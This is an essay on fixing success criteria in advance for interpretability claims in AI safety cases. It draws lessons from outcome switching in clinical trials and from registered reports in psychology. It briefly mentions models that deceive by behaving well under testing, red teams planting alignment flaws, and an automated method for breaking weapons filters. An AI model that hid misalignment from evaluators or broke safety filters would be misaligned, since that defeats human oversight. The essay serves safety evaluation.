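# Preregistered success criteria for interpretability claims used in safety arguments

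## Interpretability claims, safety cases and criteria fixed in advance

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal components and computations. AI developers hope it will reveal faults that behavioural tests miss, since a model disposed to deceive could behave well while it was being tested. Preregistration is an older practice, established in medicine and psychology, in which researchers record their hypotheses, methods and decision rules, with a date others can verify, before they see the results. It becomes relevant to interpretability when a developer offers a finding as evidence that a model is safe, because the developer must then persuade people who did not watch the research and cannot tell how many other analyses came out differently.

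In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei announced a goal for Anthropic, the AI company he runs, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he named no test for it. Anyone judging afterwards whether Anthropic succeeded will have to decide what counts as a problem, how to count "most" when nobody has a full list, how many misses and false alarms "reliably" allows, and whether interpretability gets credit for a problem that ordinary testing would have found anyway. In the same essay, Amodei also bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. Without a test, it is hard to say whether these are two different achievements or nearly the same one with two dates.

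*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term project of fully understanding how models work. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, had described a similar change at Google DeepMind. The change may well bring Anthropic closer to Amodei's aim, which was always about detection, but outsiders have no way to measure how close. The essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* raises the more basic objection that interpretability is one useful safeguard among several, and that neither it nor black-box testing is highly reliable alone. If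 that is right, a fair test would measure what interpretability adds to the other methods.

Anthropic did set itself a goal of roughly that kind. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of finished and retired goals, includes a February 2026 aim to use interpretability so that it "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had moderate confidence that it would meet this aim by the due date of 1 October. On 19 October it retired the wider goal that included the aim, reporting that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and appeared in all recent system cards, the documents that accompany its models. Anthropic did not report in the update whether interpretability had caught anything that behavioural tests had missed.

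Anthropic fared better with another goal in the same archive. It undertook to build an internal method for breaking through its weapons-related filters that would match or exceed everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such breaks. It wrote that it would judge this by reporting whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders' findings. In October it compared the two on 8 questions and 3 generations of filter. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and tied the other. The February text had no pass mark and no list of questions, so a narrower result would have been open to dispute. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) includes a promise to try not to weaken goals merely because the company cannot carry them out. Readers can check that promise much more easily for the filter goal than for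 the interpretability goal.

### What an interpretability claim asserts

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Researchers can read and change every activation, but they cannot match each one to a single concept, because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so researchers look for *features*, patterns of activity that they take to represent a concept.

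Researchers usually find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to break activations into many features, few of them active at once, and to rebuild the original activations from those few. Amodei reported over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more. The rebuilding also loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that put a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4. The model's text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

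A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out some behaviour. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". An interpretability claim is a statement about what a model represents or computes internally, offered as true on stated evidence. Here, the claim is that the model reaches Austin by way of Texas. Alternatively, Dallas and Austin might occur together so often in the training text that the model goes directly from one to the other. The model would answer "Austin" in either case, so the answer alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

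Researchers have several ways to look further:

- A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations, here perhaps "Texas is present". A successful probe shows that the information is there. It does not show that the model uses it.
- *Ablation* removes a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero. If "Austin" survives the loss of "Texas", the claim is in trouble.
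- *Activation patching* replaces activations with those from another run. Sharkey and colleagues describe moving activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is", to see whether the output changes from Paris to Rome.
- *Steering* turns a feature up or down and watches the behaviour. Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

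In the Dallas example, a researcher could replace the "Texas" feature with a "California" feature. The claim predicts that the answer will change to Sacramento, while the rival explanation predicts that it will stay Austin. If the researcher tries ten questions of this form and the swap works in seven, the claim doesn't specify whether that is enough to pass. Someone who has already seen the result is in a poor position to set the threshold.

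Interpretability researchers have commonly made the mistake of "conflating hypotheses with conclusions", as Sharkey and colleagues put it. One popular method is to collect the text that activates a component most strongly and look for a common theme. This often yields a plausible theme even for an arbitrarily chosen direction. In one experiment they cite, people assigned very different meanings to the same direction in a language model, depending on which dataset the examples came from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations to be falsifiable, and they distinguish explanations that only reproduce the model's outputs from those that also match its internal steps. Safety arguments mostly need the second kind, because the hope is to learn what the model would do in untested situations.

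### Where such a claim sits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace formal safety cases back to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The writer of a safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and splits it into smaller claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and people tend to leave it out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI framework that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two.

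Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has this layered form. Its third main claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Four subclaims support it, and the last is that such misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment, which investigated the model for harmful goals and behaviour. An interpretability claim such as "a probe for deception flagged nothing during the assessment" would fit under this last subclaim.

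How reassuring it is that the probe did not fire depends on how often it detects real flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that it fires on 90% of models with a hidden flaw and on 5% of sound ones. A negative result then multiplies the odds of a hidden flaw by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. If the probe catches only half of the flawed models, with the same false positive rate, the factor is 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. The safety argument therefore needs a detection rate measured on models whose flaws are known.

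It also matters whether a criterion is set before the results are known. A developer usually writes its own safety case and picks the evidence for it. Feakins and colleagues use the engineers' term "paper safety" for safety cases written to confirm a decision that has already been made. If the developer sets a criterion after seeing the probe's results, its safety case can become paper safety even if the developer is honest.

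### Why flexible analysis misleads

The statistical side of the problem is simple. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Run one such test where there is no real effect, and the risk of a false positive is 5%. Run 20 independent tests, and the chance that all of them correctly come out negative is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

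P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

A researcher who runs all 20 tests and publishes the best result therefore has about a 64% chance of publishing a false positive. Real analyses of one model overlap, so they are not independent, and the true figure will usually lie between 5% and 64%. Setting the significance threshold at 0.25% for each test reduces the overall risk to about 5%, but readers can apply this correction only if they know that the researcher ran 20 tests.

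Interpretability researchers make many choices, most of which have no obviously correct setting. They choose the layer to examine, the prompts, the metric (the probability of the right answer, say, or its lead over the runner-up), and the threshold above which a component counts as part of the circuit. They also choose the ablation method, which may set a component to zero, to its average value or to its value on some other prompt, and these can give different answers. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lays out 18,480 combinations of choices for a single task in GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, and concludes that circuit-level evidence is not robust to such variation.

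*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how far this can go in a neighbouring field, behavioural experiments on language models. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and could even have found three models that agreed. Vaccaro's explanation is that the expense of experiments on people discourages repeated runs, whereas another run on a model takes seconds and costs pennies. Much interpretability work on small models is just as cheap to repeat.

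Preregistration lets readers distinguish *confirmatory* work, which tests a claim fixed beforehand, from *exploratory* work, which searches data for claims worth testing. Exploration is legitimate, and interpretability could hardly exist without it, but presenting an exploratory finding as though it had passed a test is misleading. One example is *outcome switching*, which means reporting a different main outcome from the one planned without saying so. A *registered report* goes further than preregistration because a journal accepts the article on its question and methods before the results exist, so a disappointing result cannot prevent publication. Vaccaro would also have researchers disclose their pilot work. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before registering the sixteenth has done nothing wrong, but may have picked the one prompt that gives the expected pattern.

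### Hypothesis, threshold, decision

"Fixing the criteria in advance" can mean three commitments, and a study or a company may make one without the others. Amodei's target can serve as an example because the same essay describes an exercise that could have tested it. A red team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model an alignment flaw, and several blue teams tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

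The *hypothesis* states the claim being tested, for example that investigators with interpretability tools can find planted flaws, and find more of them than investigators without the tools. Writing it down prevents researchers from later swapping one claim for another, such as "finds flaws" for "is an important part of our assessments". The hypothesis does not specify how many flaws investigators must find to succeed.

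A *decision threshold* is a value fixed in advance, with a stated consequence for results on either side of it. Suppose the red team plants flaws in 50 models and the investigators find 46, or 92%. With only 50 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. If "reliably detect most" means more than half, the tools have passed easily. If it means at least 90%, they have passed on the raw count, but the data are still compatible with a true rate well below 90%. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of features, handles this with a written rule that gives each prediction one of four verdicts, depending on where the confidence interval falls relative to the threshold. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives the main reason for such thresholds, which is that a claim that misses one has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly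 weaken it to fit the data.

There are good reasons not to set one permanent number for the whole industry. Amodei thought it too early for laws to mandate interpretability tests because it was unclear what a law should require. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into rigid standards when a safety case is supposed to change with the system. A poorly chosen threshold could also reward the wrong work. These objections have much less force against a developer setting a number for its own next test, because the developer can still change the number openly. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), another interpretability study, requires any amendment to go into a dated archive before the data it governs exist. A *deviation log* records later changes, listing each departure from the plan and whether the researchers decided on it before or after seeing the affected result.

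The *decision* is what someone will do about the result. In a research paper, this can be a matter of wording. *Located but Not Releasable* pairs each possible outcome with a claim written beforehand, including a *failure branch*, the conclusion or action set in advance for a missed threshold. In a safety case, the decision has larger consequences. If the investigators find only 30 of the 50 flaws, the developer might delay the release, add monitoring, or stop counting a clean interpretability result as evidence that the model has no hidden flaws. Some of these responses are far more disruptive than others, and the temptation to pick the least disruptive is strongest once the model is finished and the result is in. A company could preregister its hypothesis and threshold, report the miss honestly, and release the model on the same day under an unchanged safety argument. This would not break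 any commitment if the company had never specified what a miss would mean.

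## Outcome switching in clinical trials

Medicine has more experience than any other field with setting success criteria in advance, and with researchers departing from them. A clinical trial usually measures many things about each patient, such as survival, blood pressure, pain and side effects, often at several times. The trial's written plan, called its protocol, should name one or two of these as the *primary outcome*, which the researchers will use to judge the treatment. The rest are secondary outcomes.

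For a long time, outsiders could rarely check whether the primary outcome in a journal article matched the one in the protocol, because few protocols were public. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) used the files of two Danish ethics committees to compare the protocols of 102 randomised trials from 1994 and 1995 with the 122 resulting articles. For 82 of the trials, the protocol or the article defined a primary outcome, and in 51 of those (62%) the two differed in a major way. Some articles dropped a planned primary outcome or demoted it to secondary. Others promoted a secondary outcome or introduced a primary outcome that was not in the protocol. None of the articles acknowledged a change. In a survey of the researchers, 42 of the 49 who replied said they had left no outcomes unreported, but the documents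 showed that all 42 had.

The reasons for these changes are less clear. In 16 of the 51 trials the changes favoured statistically significant results, but in 14 they favoured non-significant ones, and the other 21 were mixed or unclear. Chan and colleagues found better evidence of bias across all outcomes. The odds that an article reported an outcome in full were 2.4 times as high for significant benefits as for non-significant ones, and 4.7 times as high for significant harms as for non-significant ones. Switching was common and undisclosed, and reporting in general favoured significant results, but the Danish files do not show that most switches were attempts to make a failed trial look successful.

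### How a switch turns a failed trial into a success

Suppose that a drug does nothing, and that the protocol of its trial names one primary outcome and 12 secondary ones.

1. The primary outcome shows no significant difference between drug and placebo. By the protocol's own standard, the trial has failed.
2. The researchers look through the secondary outcomes. Under the usual two-sided test, chance makes a useless drug look significantly better than placebo 2.5% of the time on any one outcome. If the 12 outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one favours the drug is 1 − 0.975^12, or about 26%.
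3. The researchers open the results section of their article with the outcome that came out well. They move the planned primary outcome to a later table or leave it out.
4. Readers take the first result for the one that the trial set out to test. They assume that a useless drug would have had a 2.5% chance of producing it, when the real chance was about ten times higher.

An article that switches outcomes can still report every number accurately. Researchers can also keep the name of the planned outcome and change only its definition. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 case study that reanalysed one trial under eight definitions of "bleeding". The p-value ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89, where 0.05 or lower counts as significant. Depending on the definition, a researcher could have reported strong evidence of a benefit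 or no evidence from the same patients.

A drug company must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in an application for approval, including the exact methods of analysis. It later submits the results with the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analysis. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) looked positive.

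Non-publication and outcome switching contributed about equally to this gap. Of the 36 trials that the FDA had not judged positive, 22 never appeared in a journal. If the 51 published trials had all been reported with the FDA's verdicts, 37 of them (73%) would have looked positive. Switching accounted for the rest of the gap. In 11 articles, the planned primary outcome was not significant, but a positive result was highlighted as though it were the primary one. Nine of these articles omitted the planned outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence than the positive result. Together, non-publication and selective reporting made the drugs look 32% more effective than they did in the FDA's full data.

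Few of the articles named a primary outcome, so Turner and colleagues had to choose one, and they took whichever comparison of drug and placebo came first. That is a reasonable guide to what a reader would have taken away, but a weaker guide to what the authors intended.

### Results before and after registration

Chan and colleagues recommended that researchers register trials and make protocols public before the trials end. The United States already had a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, which a 1997 law had created. From 2005, member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients, which gave researchers everywhere a strong reason to use such registers.

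*Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) checked how well registration was working in 323 cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials published in high-impact journals in 2008. Only 147 (46%) were adequately registered, with a clear primary outcome named before the trial ended, and 89 were not registered at all. Among the 147, the published outcomes differed from the registered ones in 46 (31%). The effect of the change could be assessed in only 23 of these, but it favoured significant results in 19, a much clearer direction than in the Danish trials. The fall from 62% to 31% is weak evidence of improvement, because the two studies covered different kinds of trial and Chan and colleagues compared publications with full protocols.

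Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined whether trials succeeded less often after registration was introduced. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

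Among the later 25 trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to lead with those results, 12 to 14 of the 25 would have looked successful, depending on whether the 12 include the two real successes. That is 48% to 56%, very close to the old rate.

The match is suggestive, but Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the fall. Registration and publication date coincide perfectly in their sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. They found little evidence that the fall came from comparing new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because the share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Improvements in ordinary heart care could explain the fall, because they left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute's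 greater involvement could also explain it, since the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones themselves.

The timing of registration is another problem. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry predated publication, and 12 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 1997, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist. For those trials, the register cannot have listed the outcome from the start, so at most it prevented a late switch.

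### COMPare and its 58 letters

In 2015 a group at Oxford began checking trials as they were published and asking the journals to correct the record. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) covers all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines under which authors should report every planned outcome and disclose, with reasons, any change made since the trial began. The team compared each article with a public protocol from before the trial began or, if there was none, with the registry entry from before that date. If the authors openly declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

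The 67 trials had 97 planned primary outcomes and 818 planned secondary outcomes. The published articles left out 19 of the primary and 367 of the secondary outcomes, a total of 386, or 42%. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The team found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%) and sent a correction letter about each to the journal that had published it. The journals published 23 of these.

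| Journal | Trials checked | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | New outcomes added silently | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 32 | 5 | 5 (online, some also in print) |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 25 | 2 | 2 (online) |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 53 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 192 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 63 | 20 | 0 |

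These figures measure compliance with a reporting rule, not how many trials reached a wrong conclusion, which COMPare did not try to establish. A trial that dropped one minor secondary outcome without saying so counts as misreported, just like a trial that hid its primary outcome. Articles in the *New England Journal* did very well on primary outcomes but omitted more than half of the planned secondary ones.

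The editors raised several objections:

- *Annals* editors thought that COMPare treated the original plan as sacred. Planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, they wrote, and pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". COMPare replied that CONSORT allows changes as long as authors disclose them.
- The same editors called registry entries outdated and vague, and preferred to rely on protocols. COMPare had also preferred protocols, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public one from before the trial. In one case the article promised the protocol on request, and when the team asked, the company Gilead replied that it was confidential.
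- The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* pleaded lack of space. COMPare pointed out that articles routinely had room for outcomes that nobody had planned.
- *JAMA* found the letters repetitive and short on detail. The team rewrote its later letters to list every misreported outcome, and *JAMA* published none of those either.
- The *New England Journal* wrote that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. The comparison had taken COMPare's researchers between one and seven hours per trial.

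The *New England Journal* also gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of one trial. Goldacre and colleagues say that all six objections were mistaken, and that in one the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment. The COMPare team knew of two errors of its own among 756 discrepancies.

*Annals* made the more serious objection that its review of some of the trials had found nothing that would change their interpretation. COMPare accepted that many discrepancies are harmless, but argued that a permissive culture also lets harmful ones through. This seems right, because an editor who excuses undeclared changes as harmless does so after seeing the results.

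The trial teams were more willing to engage than the editors. In a companion *COMPare* paper (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues report that 20 teams replied to the 23 published letters. Eight acknowledged a specific discrepancy, most of them with caveats, and only one trial received a formal correction of its outcomes. One team blamed the word limit for not fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, although its article included 16 unplanned outcomes. Three teams thought their mistake was failing to update the register afterwards, but updating it would have made the entry match the article and left the switch undisclosed.

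The PATHWAY-2 team, which ran a trial of blood pressure drugs, had a better argument. It had listed its outcomes before anyone knew which patients had received which drug, so it could not have changed them to suit the results. COMPare answered that under CONSORT, authors should disclose any change made since the start of the trial, blind or not. Blinding removes most of the risk, but readers can take that into account only if the article reports the change. COMPare also found that different public records listed conflicting planned outcomes for this trial.

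### How common switching is now

Prieto and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of 89 articles, which estimated that about a third of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. They also cite a more encouraging review of 600 trials. The reviewers found a protocol or registry record for only 123, but judged that 110 of those carried no risk of biased reporting of the primary outcome. The two findings are compatible, since a discrepancy can have an innocent explanation. The second finding also excludes the roughly four-fifths of trials for which the reviewers found no record.

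Recent estimates depend heavily on which version of the registry entry the checker uses. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025) covered 122 drug trials. The primary outcome changed in 71% of them between the first registry entry and the last, and in 7% between the last entry and the article. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (2026) used the last entry and found changed primary outcomes in 8 of 45 trials, though a check against the first entry might well have found more.

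*Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) examined the full registry histories of 54 trials. In 26 of them (48%), researchers had added, removed, reclassified or substantially redefined a primary outcome. Including smaller changes, researchers had altered outcomes in 51 trials, and in 46 of these they did not acknowledge it in either the register or the article. They registered most of the changes after they had finished collecting data for the primary outcome, and in more than a third of the 51 trials they registered changes after the article was published. Changing the register after publication can make it match the article. The sample is small, and the two reviewers initially agreed on the seriousness of the changes in only 74% of trials. Many of the smaller changes only made a vague outcome more specific.

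### What made registration bite

Criteria set in advance had the most force at the FDA, which had a dated protocol naming the primary outcome, statisticians who reanalysed the data, and the power to refuse approval. The 11 antidepressant trials with switched outcomes could mislead journal readers, but the FDA had already classed all 11 as negative or questionable. But its reviews did little for doctors because they were hard to obtain. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

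Public registers made trial entries available to readers, but they protect readers only if readers check the version from the right date. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version of an entry, yet a reader who opens only the current one may see an outcome the researchers have rewritten. The entry also has to be precise. Listing "bleeding" as the outcome is not enough if eight definitions of it give eight different answers, so Prieto and colleagues want entries to specify the measurement, the time point and the method of analysis.

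Someone has to compare the reported outcomes with the registered ones. COMPare had planned to continue beyond six weeks, but stopped because of the workload and because journals rejected its letters. Journals could do the comparison with less work, since an editor who spots an apparent discrepancy can ask the authors to explain it before publication. Registered reports involve editors even earlier. *JAMA* told COMPare that it already checked carefully for discrepancies, but 11 of the 13 *JAMA* trials that COMPare examined had them.

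The penalty was the weakest part. The editors' committee threatened to reject unregistered trials, but Mathieu and colleagues found 89 of them in leading journals, so even this threat was not fully credible. Switching outcomes was much less risky. Researchers could satisfy the registration rule by naming one outcome, publish another, and expect at worst a letter to the editor, which the journal would probably reject.

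## Registered reports in psychology and machine learning

Psychology took up preregistration after a large attempt to replicate its published findings mostly failed. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies and reported the results in 2015. Of the original studies, 97 had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36 of the replications did, and the average effect in the replications was half as large (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021, *Comparing dream to reality*).

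A replication can fail by chance or because of important differences from the original study, but psychologists also had two reasons to distrust the original results. Researchers could try many analyses and report only the one that worked, and journals preferred to publish positive results. Preregistering the analysis plan helps with the first problem, but a journal can still reject a preregistered study because it found no effect. Registered reports are meant to address both problems.

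### Acceptance before the results exist

A registered report goes through peer review twice. At stage 1, researchers submit their research question, any preliminary evidence and the study they propose to run. If the reviewers think the question is important and the methods are good, the journal gives the article "in-principle acceptance", a commitment to publish whatever the results. The researchers then run the study. At stage 2, the reviewers check only whether the researchers did what they proposed and interpreted the results responsibly. In 2013, the neuroscience journal *Cortex* became the first to accept registered reports, according to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*. The Center for Open Science reported in *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) that 295 journals offered the format by June 2021.

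In ordinary publishing, a researcher with a null result has an incentive to look for a positive one among the secondary measures or to abandon the article. After in-principle acceptance, a null result is as publishable as a positive one, and switching outcomes would put the acceptance at risk. Reviewers also see the design before the study is run, so they can ask for a larger sample if the planned one is too small.

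### Why registered reports find fewer positive results

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 published registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

Scheel and colleagues think it plausible that registered reports have less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both. The main rival explanation is that registered reports and standard papers tested different kinds of hypotheses. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt an idea or want to recheck someone else's finding. *Registered Reports* introduced an early special issue of *Social Psychology* that consisted of 15 articles replicating important results. If many registered reports test doubtful claims, honest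 researchers will get fewer positive results from them.

Some arithmetic helps here. The expected share of positive results is

share positive = (share of hypotheses that are true × power) + (share that are false × false positive rate)

where power is the chance that a study detects a real effect. Suppose that half of the hypotheses are true, power is 80%, and the false positive rate is 5%. The expected share is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 43%, which is close to the figure for registered reports. To get 96% without any selection, nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every study would need power of 96% or more. Even if psychologists never tested a false hypothesis, 80% power would give only 80% positive results. So differences in the hypotheses could explain a good part of the gap, but it is very hard to explain the 96% without selective reporting. Haeffel (2022),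 in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, draws the same conclusion from this winning streak, given how often findings fail to replicate.

Parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy, is a useful comparison because most scientists think there is no real effect to find. It had a prototype of registered reports long before mainstream psychology did. According to *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026), these early reports contained fewer significant results than the field's traditional articles. If there is nothing to find, the extra significant results in the traditional articles were false positives.

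A low rate of positive results would be no advantage if the studies were poor, so Soderberg, Errington and colleagues asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 comparison articles. Half of the comparison articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and half covered similar topics in the same journals. Each reviewer read a registered report and a matched article in random order, and rated the question and methods before reading the results. The registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. The Center for Open Science described the advantage as substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis, and slight for the novelty of the question.

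Studies were not randomly assigned to the format, so more careful researchers may have preferred it, or researchers may have used it for their better projects. Several of the study's authors also worked at the Center for Open Science, which campaigns for registered reports. The study described its evidence as preliminary and called for a randomised trial. Five years later, *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of the research in psychology, still found the evidence limited.

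### How often researchers depart from their plans

Most preregistered studies are not registered reports. The researchers upload a plan to a public website, often without review. From 2015 the journal *Psychological Science* gave a badge to articles with such a plan, and Claesen and colleagues checked all 23 articles that had earned one by November 2017. These articles had 38 plans, but the team had to set aside 11 before it could compare them with the articles. In four cases the team could not tell which document was the final plan, and the other seven plans left out basic details, such as the statistical analysis.

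Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that they did not fully disclose. Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding participants (12 studies). Such changes can easily affect a result, although the team did not measure whether they had. Some departures were trivial, as when researchers who had planned to test 80 children recruited 81 by mistake and disclosed it.

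Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, collected similar figures from several fields:

| Field | Studies examined | Share with at least one departure |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology (the badge articles) | 27 | 93% |
| Psychology (another sample) | 98 | 59% |
| Neuroscience | 92 | 84% |
| Exercise trials in cancer patients | 31 | 87% |
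| Gambling research | 20 | 65% (undisclosed only) |
| Mainly clinical trials | 1,113 | 41% to 75% (outcomes only) |

The neuroscience figure comes from Peter Clayson's study of experiments that record the brain's electrical activity. His team found 385 preregistered studies, of which 92 had led to published papers. The Transmitter reports that only 15 of the 92 fully followed their plans, and that Clayson suspects busy researchers of neglecting small details, not of fraud. His sample included registered reports, so reviewers evidently miss some deviations in the second round of review.

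*The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of preregistration in the field, covers 300 preregistered studies. It found that plans often lacked the detail needed to carry out the studies, and that undisclosed departures from the plans were frequent. It did not find improvement over time. Plans written on more comprehensive templates were usually more detailed, which suggests that using such templates is an easy way to improve plans.

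The same group tested whether ordinary preregistration affects results. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The share of positive results was nearly the same (69% and 68%), and effect sizes did not differ significantly. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, averaging 960 participants against 537. The group concluded that preregistration did not appear to prevent p-hacking, which is adjusting an analysis until the result is significant.

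The difference between these figures and the 44% for registered reports doesn't establish that only the stricter format works. Some of it comes from counting, because Scheel and colleagues took the first hypothesis in each article and van den Akker's group counted many results per study. Larger samples also detect more real effects, which could hide a fall in false positives. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an unreviewed plan can be too vague to restrict anybody, and its author still needs results that journal editors like.

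### The retraction of a paper about rigour

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, by Protzko and colleagues. Its authors included Brian Nosek, the director of the Center for Open Science, and a member of Data Colada, a blog known for exposing flawed research. The Center promoted the paper in a post called *the reforms are working*.

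Four laboratories had spent years looking for new effects in pilot studies. Each chose four promising ones and tested each again in a preregistered study with about 1,500 participants or more. The effect was significant in 13 of these 16 confirmatory tests. All four laboratories then repeated every study, and 55 of the 64 replications (86%) succeeded, compared with an average of around 50% in earlier projects. Protzko and colleagues credited the improvement to "rigour-enhancing" practices, namely confirmatory tests, large samples, preregistration and open methods. They also stated that all analyses were preregistered, both for the individual studies and for the project as a whole.

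Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer looked for the preregistration of the overall analysis. They wrote to the authors, who at first could not say whether one existed, according to Bak-Coleman's blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023). Bak-Coleman suggests that the reputation of authors such as Nosek may have made reviewers feel less need to look for the document.

*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, a 2024 critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer, reports that the analyses of replicability were not preregistered as claimed, and that replicability was not the project's original outcome. The project had set out to study the "decline effect", the idea that an effect shrinks merely because scientists keep investigating it. The published paper reported finding no decline, but took its title and main conclusion from the replication rate. This closely resembles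 the outcome switching that COMPare found in clinical trials.

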